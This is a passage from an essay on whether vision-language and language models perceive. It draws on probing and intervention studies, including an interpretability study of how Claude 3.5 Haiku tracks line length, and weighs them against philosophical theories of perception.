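| Say which of two objects is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
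| Choose the picture with the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different object among three or four | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The whole models often did no better with the images than with a blank one, and tended to favour the same options in both conditions. Fu and colleagues could still read the relevant information from most layers of the language model, so it had not been lost on the way. Training a few extra vectors to improve the prompt helped only slightly. When they gave each component the same amount of further training, training the language model usually helped most. In the matching tasks, this increased the language model's attention to the marked points.

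The comparison favors the encoder because the researchers supplied the rule for using its output, including which points to compare and what counted as a match. The whole model had to work this out from a written question and find the labels in the picture. It attended more to the points after training, which suggests that finding them was part of the difficulty. A model may register everything around label B and still be unable to find the label itself.

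The models in this study are now old, but newer work also finds failures on visual tasks. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, 2026) reports that vision-language models fail to judge the slant of a surface from its texture. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do much better with named shapes than with unnamed ones, even when their internal activity contains enough information about both. Teaching them arbitrary names for new shapes removed much of the difference. The models seem to compare labels more readily than shapes, so a visible difference without a name may never affect the answer.

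### Does the encoder perceive, or the whole model?

The matching results for a single scene are the most interesting for perception because they resemble constancy, which Burge takes to be the mark of perception. The two images differed in lighting or viewpoint, but DINOv2's activity for a given point remained similar enough to pick it out about four times in five. If Burge is right, one might credit the encoder with representing the point as the same. But he also holds that perception comes with memory and anticipation that guide action, and the encoder only passes its output on.

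On Dilworth's view, neither the encoder nor the passive television system perceives, because neither becomes ready to do anything about the scene. The whole model does become ready to answer. But if its answers don't depend on which object is closer, the model has acquired no disposition towards that difference and does not perceive it, even though its encoder registers it.

It is also hard to say where the visual part of such a model ends. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about which parts of an image belong to the same object built up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) disabled the attention in an encoder, so that its representation of each image patch could no longer use information from the other patches. The language model made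 up for much of the loss when identifying parts of objects. It could rebuild high-level features that the encoder's last layers normally supply, but not some of the low-level features from the early layers. If the language model does part of the visual processing, we can't assume that the encoder does all the seeing and the language model only interprets its output.

People can also respond to differences they do not report. Schubert's examples include people with blindsight who can put a card through a slanted slot, and people with "deaf hearing", who react to sounds but report no sensation of them.

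The comparison with blindsight is limited. When people with blindsight are asked to guess, visual information influences their guesses, but Fu and colleagues' models were often at chance although they also had to choose an option. The information in these models is more like a representation that never leaves the visual system. Phillips would not count such a representation as perception by the person, because it cannot guide what the person does. A robot would be more like a person with blindsight if its encoder guided its arm through a slot while its language model did no better than chance on questions about the slot's angle.

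### Reading a state and changing it

The findings about encoders come from probes. A probe is a simple formula or classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activity. In the simplest case,

estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activities of n units, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. Researchers then test the probe on new inputs and often report R², the proportion of the variation in the property that the probe's estimates account for. An R² of 1 means every estimate is exactly right, and 0 means the probe does no better than giving the average every time.

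With enough units, a probe may fit accidental patterns and appear to find information that isn't there. To check for this, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained every probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and tested whether the real probe beat 95 per cent of the retrained ones. It also warns that the information may still be present when a probe fails this test, since a different kind of probe might find it.

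A successful probe does not show that training produced the state. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) looked for states resembling human illusions in networks trained to remove noise. The trained networks did better than the typical network with random weights, but in one architecture some random networks did equally well. On the functional-history view, a state in a random network represents nothing, even if a probe can detect it.

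Most importantly, a probe may detect a distinction that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to intervene. They can erase the information, as in the experiment on grammatical number, or replace the activity that carries it with activity from a different input, and see whether the output changes as expected. Suppose researchers give a vision-language model a photograph of a red flower and replace the activity for red with the activity for blue. If the model then answers "blue" when asked about the colour but still identifies the flower correctly, its answer about colour depended on that activity.

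### Tracking the length of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used both methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their company, Anthropic. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025. Much of the text such models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to keep track of how many characters the line contains. People can see when they are running out of room, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, which do not come with their lengths.

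One of the test passages had lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line had reached 42, and the next word was "aluminum". Adding a space and this word would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line, and it did. It also correctly stayed on the same line in a variant where the next word was "tin", which brings the line to only 46.

A probe of the network's activity after one of the first layers recovered the number of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activity for each count from 1 to 150 lay on a curve that twisted through six dimensions. Ten overlapping features, which are recurring patterns of activity, covered the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The curve lets the network keep neighbouring counts distinct without very high activity for the highest ones. The probe's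 accuracy did not reveal this arrangement, and could have suggested that the activity simply grows with the count.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the activity in those six dimensions. The model's predictions became much worse where a line should end, and hardly changed elsewhere. In a more precise experiment, they replaced the activity for one count with that for another:

new activity = a − μ₄₂ + μ꜀

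Here a is the model's activity at the end of the "aluminum" passage, μ₄₂ is its average activity for a count of 42, and μ꜀ is its average for some other count, c. Changing c changed whether the model started a new line, even though the text stayed the same. The model therefore uses these states to determine where the line should end.

The model uses several attention heads, components that relate one token to others, to compare the count with the width of the earlier lines. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but together the heads distinguish all the distances that matter. The model combines the result with the length of the word it is about to output.

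Because they knew how the count works, the researchers could also disrupt it. Some of the heads that attend to the start of the line also respond to the pair of symbols "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. When the researchers put "@@" into the passage without changing the length of the line, these heads partly shifted their attention to it, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had a modest effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction came mainly from code.

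### Seeing the line or counting it

Gurnee and colleagues describe this as perception. They suggest that the early layers of a language model are responsible for "*seeing* the input", as the early layers of a vision network are. They compare the ten features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. They compare the features for the remaining space to boundary cells, which fire when the animal is a certain distance from a wall. They acknowledge that these comparisons are imperfect. The features for higher counts cover wider ranges, much as people and animals distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. Gurnee and colleagues call the effect of "@@" a visual illusion, but they do not claim that it is directly analogous to human illusions.

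The paper's subtitle, however, calls the task counting, and the mechanism supports that description. Heads in the first layer estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the line began, at about four characters each, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The token lengths come from the model's weights. Someone taking dictation over the telephone could similarly work out when her line was full without seeing it, if she knew how to spell the words.

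Counting does not rule out perceiving, since people can perceive roughly how many dots are on a page. It is harder to say whether the model's input is sensory. If perception requires a sensor that responds to a physical stimulus, a sequence of tokens does not qualify. If Yetman is right that text can be a source of perceptual signal, the line is a better candidate for something perceived than a tomato described in a sentence, because the line itself is in the prompt and nobody has reported its length.

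The count has something like constancy. Seven long words and twelve short ones can both fill 42 characters, and the model's state follows the number of characters even though the tokens differ. The count can also be wrong, as the "@@" experiment suggests. But a clerk adding up a column of figures can also get the same total from different figures, and sometimes makes mistakes, and we don't say that she perceives the total. Since constancy and error don't distinguish her sum from a perceptual state, Burge also has to say what makes the input sensory and what makes the response to it perception instead of calculation.

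Probes and interventions cannot answer that question. A pocket calculator would pass both tests, since an engineer could read a number from its memory, change it, and watch the result on the display change. If a vision-language model passed them, that would show that it uses information about a surface, which is far more than its answers alone can show. Whether this use amounts to perceiving the surface depends on a theory of perception. Similarly, an engineer could open Block's two computers and tell which one worked in binary, but Block and Dilworth never disagreed about that.
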